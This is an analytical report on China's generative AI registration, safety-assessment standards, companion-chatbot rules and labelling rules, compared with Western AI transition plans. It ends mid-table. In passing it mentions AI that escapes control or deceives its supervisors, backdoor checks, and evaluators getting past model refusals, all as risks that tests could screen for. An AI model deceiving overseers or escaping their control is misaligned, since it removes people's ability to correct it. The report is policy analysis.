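# China's adoption of AI safety institutes, risk frameworks and labeling rules, 2023–2026

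## What the Western plans ask for and how China makes AI rules

Since 2023 China has regulated generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Before launching a public generative AI service, a company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The company must also label what the service produces as AI-generated. By 2026 a Chinese standards committee had published three versions of a framework on AI risks. In February 2025 Chinese institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers.

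Western researchers, campaigners and company heads have proposed measures with names similar to China's, but for a rather different purpose. They want the world to get safely through the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Their proposals, called transition plans, set out what governments and companies should do as AI approaches and then passes human ability. Because China already has registration, labels, a risk framework and something like a safety institute, some Western observers conclude that countries are converging on the same AI safety policies.

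The plans are only proposals, and Western governments have enacted little of them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described US legislation on AI as largely stalled, with movement possible once the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A Chinese rule that matches a plan may therefore have no counterpart in American law. A match also doesn't mean that China borrowed the idea. Its registration rule took effect in August 2023, before the main plans, which date from 2024 to 2026.

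### Five transition plans

Proposals for governing AI have multiplied since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) covers only the international ones, which were numerous enough for a review of where they agree and disagree. The deepest dispute is over whether AI development should stop.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on the security risks of advanced AI, assumes in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that AI could drive humanity extinct. It wants national laws and institutions that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions that could withstand rivalry between states. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, also want a halt, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*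 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the training of new models, tracks AI chips and bans some research.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes prohibiting superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines expert-level intelligence with broad scope and the ability to act on its own. He would let development of AI below that threshold continue under tightening rules.

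Two other plans reject a halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that militaries want exactly the abilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They expect fear to restrain states instead, because rivals could corrupt the training runs or attack the data centres of any state that races for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

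Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, government power to block risky training, and a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors. The limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic already uses a 14-day wait internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

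The table below sorts the plans' demands by type of measure. "None" means a plan's main proposals don't include the measure. The ControlAI column follows ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House that turned the organisation's programme into specific requests.

| Measure | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | *Keep the Future Human* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Amodei |
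|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | Asks: turn the US institute into a regulator | None; a treaty coalition does the checking | None; national authorities approve models | Asks: use them to share threat intelligence | None; wants evaluators inside companies |
| Testing before release | Asks, as part of licensing | None; wants the stop to come before training | Asks: audits and simulated attacks for stronger systems | Asks: mandatory government tests of safeguards | Asks: testing and auditing |
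| Risk frameworks | Asks: risk plans from licence applicants | None | Asks: risk tiers and safety cases | None; relies on liability | Asks: mandatory risk assessments |
| Registration or licensing | Asks: three kinds of licence | Asks: approval of mid-sized training runs | Asks: registration, and pre-approval for AGI | Prefers liability for developers; asks for licences on chip sales | None |
| Incident reporting | None | None; reporting duties concern chips | None; reporting duties concern computation | Encourages firms to share security incidents | Welcomes a US–China incident hotline |
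| Content labels | None | None | None | None; wants IDs for AI agents | None |
| Limits on training | Asks: ban on superintelligence and on AI improving AI | Asks: ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Asks: ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | Rejects a voluntary moratorium | Asks: speed limits; rejects a pause |
| International agreement | Asks: a deal built on American standards | Asks: this is the core of the plan | Asks: US–China agreement and a new agency | Asks: a ban on releasing the most dangerous model weights | Asks: coordination with China, with export controls kept |

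The plans set very different limits on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their treaty would ban a new run of that size, while under Aguirre's scheme its size alone would not trigger registration, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP.

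MIRI sets its compute limit low because it does not trust compute to stay a good measure of ability. By the estimate it uses, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, so what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about a ninth of that in two years. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models over time. MIRI proposes restricting research for the same reason, though it concedes that doing so is normally a bad idea.

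ControlAI's and Aguirre's licensing plans look closest to Chinese practice. ControlAI wants a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a risk plan that includes shutdown procedures. Data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Developers building on a licensed model would need an application licence, for which they would declare the purpose and sector. An application much like one already approved would pass automatically. Of the three licences, this one is closest to China's registration of public services, because it applies when someone puts a model to use.

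In the *Appendixes* to the essay, Aguirre grades AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong only in intelligence. Systems like these would need no permission for training and at most a safety case before use, which is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm stays below a set level. A system strong in two of the three would have to be registered before training and pass independent audits before deployment. A system strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety plan in advance, and later a guarantee of bounded risk and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. These rules leave a narrow legal route to AGI below the compute cap, which seems slightly inconsistent with the essay's call to prohibit AGI.

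Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing suits AI developers, because good practice changes from year to year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather presume that a developer shares responsibility when someone uses its system to cause grave harm, and let the developer find the best safeguards. They make an exception for testing whether a model would help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Only governments can do this properly, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

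The MIRI paper argues that an AI system may be dangerous before it is released, so testing before release may not be enough. Once a system capable of catastrophic harm exists, the paper argues, someone has to control every use of it as well as its training, and nobody can reliably predict at what scale such a system will appear. A government could rigorously test every public model and still miss a dangerous system that hasn't been released.

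The phrase "safety institute" covers very different bodies even within the West, so a Chinese body could resemble one of them and not the others. The US institute began as a testing and research body inside the Department of Commerce. ControlAI would make it an independent regulator with commissioners from both parties, fees from the companies it supervises, and a board that could order a model shut down. In a separate brief, ControlAI urges every country to do the same with its own institute. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the institutes mainly as a place for companies and security agencies to exchange warnings. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen the American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the main federal institution for the safety of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of ability at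 a given time).

Content labels rarely appear in this literature, and none of the five plans makes them a main proposal. This is probably because the planners worry about weapons and loss of control, which labels do little to prevent. ControlAI belongs to a campaign to ban deepfakes, yet its requests to the White House contain no labelling rule. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI-made misinformation and suggest better forecasting by AI as a remedy. Their closest proposal to a label is a unique identifier that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person or company.

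All five plans need China's cooperation, mostly in controlling chips, training runs and the most dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would give Beijing one of the two founding seats on the treaty's executive council, though they judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. ControlAI hopes that China will accept American standards.

### How a Chinese rule gets its force

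Chinese AI policy comes in instruments of very unequal weight, and English translations tend to flatten the differences.

| Instrument | Issued by | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; ranks above everything below | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government | Binding, within the laws | Network data security regulations |
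| Department rule | Ministries and agencies, often jointly | Binding, within laws and regulations | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding technical requirements | GB 45438-2025, on AI labels |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary unless a rule or regulator relies on it | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
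| Framework or guideline | Standards committees, ministries | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework |

Under the Legislation Law, a ministry can issue a department rule that adds to people's duties only if the rule has a basis in a law or an act of the State Council, and the fines a ministry can set alone are small. The 2023 measures on generative AI therefore rely on existing statutes for most of their penalties. A document's title is a poor guide to its legal rank, because Chinese agencies use the word "measures" (*banfa*) both for formal department rules and for less formal documents.

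Standards are not part of this hierarchy of legislation, but they may affect a company more. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes mandatory standards as having nearly the authority of law, and sometimes more practical weight for compliance staff. For example, a general duty to label doesn't tell an engineer how large a label must be, but the labelling standard requires the text on an image to be at least 5% of the shortest side in height. Even a mandatory standard can have optional parts, and this one permits hidden watermarks inside the content but does not require them.

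Recommended standards, marked by a T in their number, can become binding in practice. If the CAC uses one to judge applications for registration, a company that ignores it risks not being able to launch.

The CAC leads on generative AI. It is also a Communist Party office, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the foreword to the labelling standard names that Party office as the body that proposed and manages the standard. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and electronics and issues some AI rules jointly with the CAC. MIIT also promotes the industry, so it has reasons to care about growth as well as risk.

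TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, does much of the drafting and wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. Companies also help draft standards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, found that 10 of the 17 companies behind a December 2024 safety pledge had contributed to a set of generative AI standards issued the following year. Those standards included tests that the companies' own products would face.

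### The double meaning of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attackers. A translator has to render *rengong zhineng anquan* as "AI safety", "AI security" or both, and the choice can make the same document read as technical guidance or as a policing measure.

Western usage also mixes "safety" and "security". ControlAI wants to rename the American safety institute a "security institute", and Hendrycks and colleagues classify loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as "AI security". Official Chinese usage differs in that *anquan* also includes political security, the protection of Party rule.

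Colville's evidence is the 2025 standards, which list 31 risks for developers to guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list, including threats to national unity and social stability. A body involved in the drafting also helped produce sample test questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The questions are a commercial supplement and lack the authority of the standards, but they suggest how people close to the drafting interpret them.

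Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, alongside official programmes. These few prompts show that political *anquan* affects chatbots' answers, but not how common such answers are or whether the same companies also test for dangerous abilities.

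### Five questions and three kinds of similarity

Given all this, a shared label such as "safety framework" settles very little. Five questions help to establish what a given Chinese measure amounts to:

1. What legal force does it have? A company can ignore a framework in a way that it cannot ignore a mandatory standard.
2. Which risk does it target? "Risk" might mean a forbidden political statement, a fraud, a biological weapon or an AI that escapes control.
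3. When does it apply? MIRI's draft bites before training, a registration rule before launch, and a label only once content exists.
4. Who checks, and can that body refuse? A regulator that can block a launch differs from an institute that can only publish its findings. ControlAI wants its regulator to be independent too, which is hard to picture where the regulator is itself a Party office.
5. What evidence shows that anyone uses it? Published refusals, penalties or test results count for more than the text of a rule.

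The answers also separate three claims that people confuse when they speak of convergence, the growing similarity of countries' policies. Policies may be similar in name, as when two countries each have a "safety institute". They may be similar in function, stopping the same kind of model at the same stage. Or governments may act for similar reasons, such as worry about the same harm. Convergence in any of these senses is a change over time, so a resemblance at one moment is not enough to show it.

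The existing debate mixes claims about reasons with claims about function. According to the China Media Project, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sees international concerns about existential risk entering Chinese policy documents, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Both are claims about reasons. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, points to the similar safeguards that Chinese and Western companies have promised. This is closer to a claim about function, though promises are weak evidence for it. Colville replies that political control comes first in China. That is a good objection to Clark's claim as worded, but a weaker one to Sheehan's, because a government can add catastrophic risks to its list while keeping political security at the top.

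How much China's reasons for restricting AI matter depends on what one wants from China. Scher and colleagues expect some supporters of a halt to care little about AI escaping control and more about unemployment or unstable relations between states. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Washington worked with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. Matching functions that each side can verify would achieve much of what both plans want, even if the governments' motives differ. But the restrictions might not last, because a government that restricts AI mainly to protect its own rule has less reason to keep a restriction that stops serving that purpose.

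## Registration of generative AI services before launch

A company needs a registration number before it can launch a chatbot for the Chinese public. To get one, it has to test the chatbot against a published standard, send the results to the regulator and let officials try the model themselves.

### From filing algorithms to testing models

The procedure began with rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide what video or news item a person sees next. The rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, took effect on 1 March 2022. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file its algorithm and a self-assessment with the CAC within ten working days of launch. A company that refused to correct a breach, or committed a serious one, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000),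 according to the penalty clause reproduced in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

The CAC's April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required companies to submit a security assessment before offering any generative AI product to the public. In July, seven central government agencies issued the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August. The final version requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

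That narrowing seems to have exempted few services. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the duty generally applies to every public chatbot and image generator, including those that customers use through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The final text of the Interim Measures doesn't mention launch. Article 17 refers companies to older assessment rules and the 2022 filing procedure, so approval before launch depends more on those rules and on how the CAC runs the process than on the wording of the Measures.

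The exemptions matter more for the transition plans. Under Article 2, companies, universities and other bodies can research, develop and use generative AI without registering, as long as they don't offer it to the mainland public. This exempts a bank's internal assistant and a laboratory's most advanced unreleased model. The second case worries Scher and colleagues at MIRI most. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* adds that the registry also misses military research and overseas operations.

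### Full registration and the local procedure

Chinese regulators run two procedures for generative AI, in addition to the older algorithm filing. A company with its own model needs full registration (*bei'an*), while a company whose product calls a model that someone else has registered can use a lighter local procedure (*dengji*). English sources often translate *bei'an* as "filing" and *dengji* as "registration", so it may be unclear which procedure their figures for "registered" services cover.

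| | Algorithm filing | Full registration (*bei'an*) | Local procedure (*dengji*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation and similar algorithms | Generative AI services with their own or a modified model | Products that call a registered model |
| Who handles it | CAC, through a national website | Provincial office, then the CAC | Local office of the CAC |
| Safety evidence | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full safety assessment report | No safety assessment report |
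| In practice | Largely a formality | Repeated testing by officials | Lighter paperwork |

Whether a company needs full registration or only the local procedure depends on how much it changes the model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a consultancy that helps foreign firms, advises that writing instructions for a registered model may be compatible with the local procedure. Changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), merging it with another model or altering its safety layer is much more likely to require full registration. This distinction makes sense for safety, because further training can make a model answer requests it used to refuse.

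The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, sets out how full registration works:

1. The company contacts the provincial internet regulator and gets a form.
2. It gathers the documents, including its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It assesses its own model, writes the report and sets up test accounts.
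4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the file goes to Beijing.
6. The CAC reviews the documents and the model a second time. It then issues a number or sends the company back to apply again.

The company has to supply test accounts both with and without its moderation filters, which let officials see what a customer would see and what the model itself produces. Outside testers of Western models often ask for this kind of access.

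ChinaTalk puts the usual wait at two to five months, with wide variation between cases.

### What the safety assessment measures

In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 wrote the first detailed test, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), and told companies to assess themselves against it when they register. Its successor is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The new standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and, according to its introduction, supports registration.

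Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups and set a minimum number of test questions for each risk. They set a minimum number of blocked keywords only for the 17 risks in the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 | 200 |
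| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | None |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Privacy, defamation, physical or mental harm | 20 | None |
| Unfitness for sensitive uses | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 | None |

The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company samples it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" material, meaning any of the first 29 risks, the company may not use that source. The company checks again after collection, then filters all the collected data. Finally, people review at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean. The 2025 standard applies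 these checks separately to text, images, audio and video. Companies that use foreign data must also mix it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but neither document defines "reasonable".

Next the company builds its test materials. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500 keywords, so the company chooses most of the list. It also needs three banks of questions, with monthly updates for most of them:

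- at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, as well as gender, age and health.

The last bank exists because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss China at all. A chatbot has to answer ordinary questions about the political system while avoiding the listed risks.

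To pass, a model must keep at least 90% of its sampled answers free of all 31 risks. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Under TC260-003, a company may conduct the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it conducts the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal assessment sign the report. One person may hold two of these roles. The company may also state that it does not meet a requirement and explain why, in which case the report concludes that the requirements are "partially met". Neither document specifies whether the CAC will register a service on that basis.

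The 2025 standard keeps the numbers but changes some other requirements. It adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a phone. It drops a 2024 clause that required companies building on someone else's model to choose a registered one. It also relaxes the rules on users who enter bad prompts. TC260-003 called for measures such as suspension after three bad prompts in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company set the number.

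### A chatbot takes the test

Suppose a company has trained a text chatbot on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find prohibited material in 120, so 97% are clean and the data passes. Software then scans 5 million and flags 75,000, so 98.5% are clean and the data passes again.

The staff then draw 1,000 questions from the main bank and judge the answers by hand. They find 930 acceptable, above the minimum of 900. Software scores the answers to another 1,000 questions and rates 915 as acceptable.

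The chatbot initially fails the refusal tests. It refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer, above the limit of 15. The engineers make it less restrictive. The second version refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but fails to refuse 18 of those it should, three more than the standard allows. A third version passes, refusing 287 of the questions it should refuse and 14 of those it should answer.

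After the company passes a test that it largely wrote itself, officials run their own. Press reports also suggest that the CAC asks for far more than the published minimums. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Those figures are at least ten times the published minimums, so the standard may be a poor guide to what companies must do to pass.

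A 90% pass mark suits minor harms, such as insults, better than severe ones. A model that gave a workable recipe for a nerve agent in one answer out of a thousand could still pass with 99.9%.

### How many services have registered

The figures below come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), through its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and two summaries by the news service MLex, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 additions are the differences between totals.

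| Period | New full registrations | Total at end | New through local procedure | Total at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

The pace of full registration is still rising, from about 37 services a month in 2025 to about 64 a month from July to October 2026. The 2026 figure is estimated from the two latest announcements, the earlier of which Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported. Use of the local procedure is growing even faster, as one would expect when more companies build on existing models than train their own.

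Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* (2025) counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025, when the CAC's count of full registrations was still in the hundreds. The larger figure probably comes from the algorithm filing system, which is easier to enter.

These counts include only services that completed registration. The CAC's announcements don't give the number of applications, failures or withdrawals, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. The Guangzhou guide shows that failure and resubmission are a normal part of the process, and ChinaTalk describes several rounds of testing. Officials probably delay registration more often than they refuse it outright, with companies adjusting their models until officials are satisfied.

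There is little public evidence of penalties for skipping registration. Where other laws set no penalty, the Interim Measures let regulators warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. The best-known early removal came on 31 July 2023, about two weeks before the Measures took effect. A leading app store took down nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to the law-firm analysis *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). The store's notice cited the earlier rules on deepfakes and similar synthetic media, and the lack of a permit. The removal at least shows that app stores can enforce a permit rule without a court or a fine.

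The CAC has since made compliance easier to see by requiring live products to display the name and number of the registered model they use. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but those removals policed content after launch and are weak evidence about registration.

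### Political content and dangerous abilities

The published minimums guarantee 1,130 questions in the test's main bank, of which 400 (35%) concern core socialist values, 450 (40%) concern discrimination, and 280 cover commerce, personal rights and reliability. The core-values group includes pornography and terrorism as well as politics. If only subversion, national security and image, and separatism count as political, the guaranteed political share is 150 questions, or 13%.

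The written minimums probably understate how much of the testing concerns politics. They leave companies to choose 870 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, and officials choose their own questions. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Axios, roughly half of the questions that models were meant to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the CAC's tests of models from companies like ByteDance and Alibaba included many questions on politically sensitive issues and on President Xi Jinping.

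None of the 31 risks is a dangerous ability as the transition plans use the term. The list contains no test of whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, break into a computer network, copy itself or deceive the people supervising it. TC260-003 mentioned such abilities only in its general provisions, which told companies to watch for long-term risks, be cautious about AI that can deceive people, self-replicate or modify itself, and attend to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The passage came with no question bank or pass mark, and GB/T 45654 omits it.

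Some dangerous requests would still fall under other headings. A bomb recipe, for example, might count as promoting terrorism or as content prohibited by law. But the assessment looks at how the chatbot answers questions, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. To find out what a model can do, evaluators usually try to get past its refusals or give it tools and a long task. Neither standard includes this kind of testing, although some state-affiliated institutes do it separately.

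The reason for the omission from the 2025 text is unclear. TC260 may have wanted the standard to contain only what an assessor can check, and left catastrophic risks to its risk framework. Whatever the reason, the text that matters for launching a product now covers those risks less than the one it replaced.

### Human-like companion services

In 2026 China extended the assessment to chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, compares the final rules with the December 2025 draft.

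The rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exclude tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version calls for the company to intervene as necessary and to contact a guardian or emergency contact, which is easier for a service with millions of users. The rules for children became stricter. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

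The draft also required a companion service to undergo a security assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds come from the draft, and the final text softened several of its other demands on companies.

User numbers measure how many people a product could harm, which makes sense for emotional dependence, but they don't measure how capable the model is. An app built on a small, old model could cross the user threshold while a far stronger one with few users stayed below it. The Western plans mostly set their thresholds by computing power or ability because they are meant to address what a single system could do. Still, a threshold based on users makes the regulator review a product again after launch, when its real behaviour is visible, and ordinary registration does this poorly.

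The first results are modest. The CAC's count for September and October 2026 included one service with human-like interaction among 133 new registrations.

### Pre-release access in the United States

In 2026 the United States arrived at a comparable system with far fewer published rules, described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the law and national security site Lawfare. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

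The American arrangement concentrates on the few most capable models, which is closer to what the transition plans propose, while China's covers any public service that might influence opinion. The Chinese procedure is more predictable, because companies can read the standard and prepare for it, even if officials ask for more than it contains. American companies know less about what would get a model held back.

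### Censorship or a working check

Critics can make a strong case that registration is censorship. The legal trigger is a service's power to sway public opinion, the first risk on the list is subversion, and ChinaTalk describes the registry as a system for monitoring AI's effect on public discourse and social stability. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, researchers asked three Chinese chatbots the same questions in simplified Chinese, from accounts set to New York. All three followed the official line on China's political system, ideology and territorial claims. This is what one would expect from the test, though three chatbots are a small sample and the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of training data or the companies' own caution.

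Other observers consider what else a government could do with the procedure. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thought that regulators elsewhere could learn from China's rules. Gradient Flow says the public registry gives a view of the industry that no other country offers. The state now has offices that receive models before launch and staff who test them with and without filters, and it has completed more than a thousand cases. Companies are used to submitting a model and waiting. If Beijing decided to screen models for help with biological weapons, it could add a requirement to a procedure that already works, while a Western government might first have to pass a law.

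The legal and administrative parts of the existing procedure would carry over well to testing for dangerous capabilities, but the technical part much less so. An official with a list of forbidden subjects can judge whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, but judging whether a model gives real help with a pathogen takes biologists, probably with classified knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. Testing for sabotage or deception takes specialists and computing power, and provincial internet offices may have little of either.

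Registration is also poorly timed for some of these risks. It comes after training and before public use, so a company can develop a dangerous model and run it internally for as long as it likes. Both standards tell companies to repeat the assessment in-house after important changes, but ChinaTalk notes that the registry generally doesn't show new versions. The CAC's latest batch, which covered two months, listed 133 services, all of them new. The announcement recorded only one change to an existing registration, though Chinese companies surely updated more than one model in that time.

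Beijing may not want stricter registration requirements. Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2025 that some officials were reluctant to regulate too heavily in case China fell behind. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) put the number of generative AI users in China above 700 million in June 2026, up 98 million in six months. Delaying the leading models for safety testing would now be disruptive, and the steady rise in registrations does not suggest that the regulator is preparing to do so.

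Much of the testing required for registration can fairly be described as censorship, but that word is too narrow for the whole system. The most useful part for a transition plan is the established practice of giving officials a model before its public release. Those officials' ability to recognise a dangerous model is unproven, because the published test doesn't require them to look for one.

### The five questions applied to registration

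1. **Legal force.** Registration is binding for public services, through a department rule. The detailed test is a voluntary standard that companies can hardly ignore, since the regulator uses it.
2. **Target.** It targets prohibited and harmful content, with political content first. Weapons and loss of control have no place among the 31 risks.
3. **Timing.** The check comes after training and before public launch. Internal use and research escape it.
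4. **Who checks.** The company tests first, then the provincial office, then the CAC, which can withhold the number. Nobody independent of the Party has the final say.
5. **Evidence of use.** There were 1,245 full registrations by 31 October 2026, and there are credible reports of repeated testing. The CAC publishes neither refusals nor test results, which leaves the strictness of the procedure largely a matter of inference.

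## Labels on AI-generated content

After a service registers and opens to the public, China's labelling rules apply to each text, picture, recording and video it produces. They also bind the social media platforms, app stores and users who pass that material on.

### From deepfakes to everything AI makes

The duty to label predates the rules on chatbots. It was already in the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, which the CAC and two ministries adopted in November 2022 and which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using deep learning, virtual reality or similar techniques to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so it covers more than deepfakes.

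Under these provisions, every provider had to add a technical mark that didn't interfere with use. Providers also had to add a conspicuous label if the result might mislead the public. The label requirement covered software that writes or chats like a person, imitates voices, creates or swaps faces, or builds realistic virtual scenes, as well as any other software that substantially changes content. The provisions forbade anyone to remove the marks and required providers to verify users' identities before letting them publish.

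They set no format, though. Each company could design its own mark, so a platform that received a file had no common signal to look for.

The CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), usually called the Labeling Measures, which set out who must label what. A mandatory standard from the Standardization Administration of China, GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, after companies had about six months to prepare.

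The Labeling Measures rank lower than their name suggests. In a question-and-answer text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the CAC calls them a "normative document" (*guifanxing wenjian*) that fills in the details of existing rules. A normative document ranks below a department rule. The Measures contain no fines of their own, and their force comes mostly from the deep synthesis provisions, the Cybersecurity Law and the mandatory standard.

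The CAC's stated concern is false information. Geopolitechs lists incidents that had caught the public's attention by then. In October 2024, fake recordings of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, complaining and swearing drew more than 120 million views. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble circulated as real. In March, a man surnamed Xu used an app to write a story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune, and the police detained him for eight days.

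### Duties along the chain

| Who | Main duties under the Labeling Measures |
|---|---|
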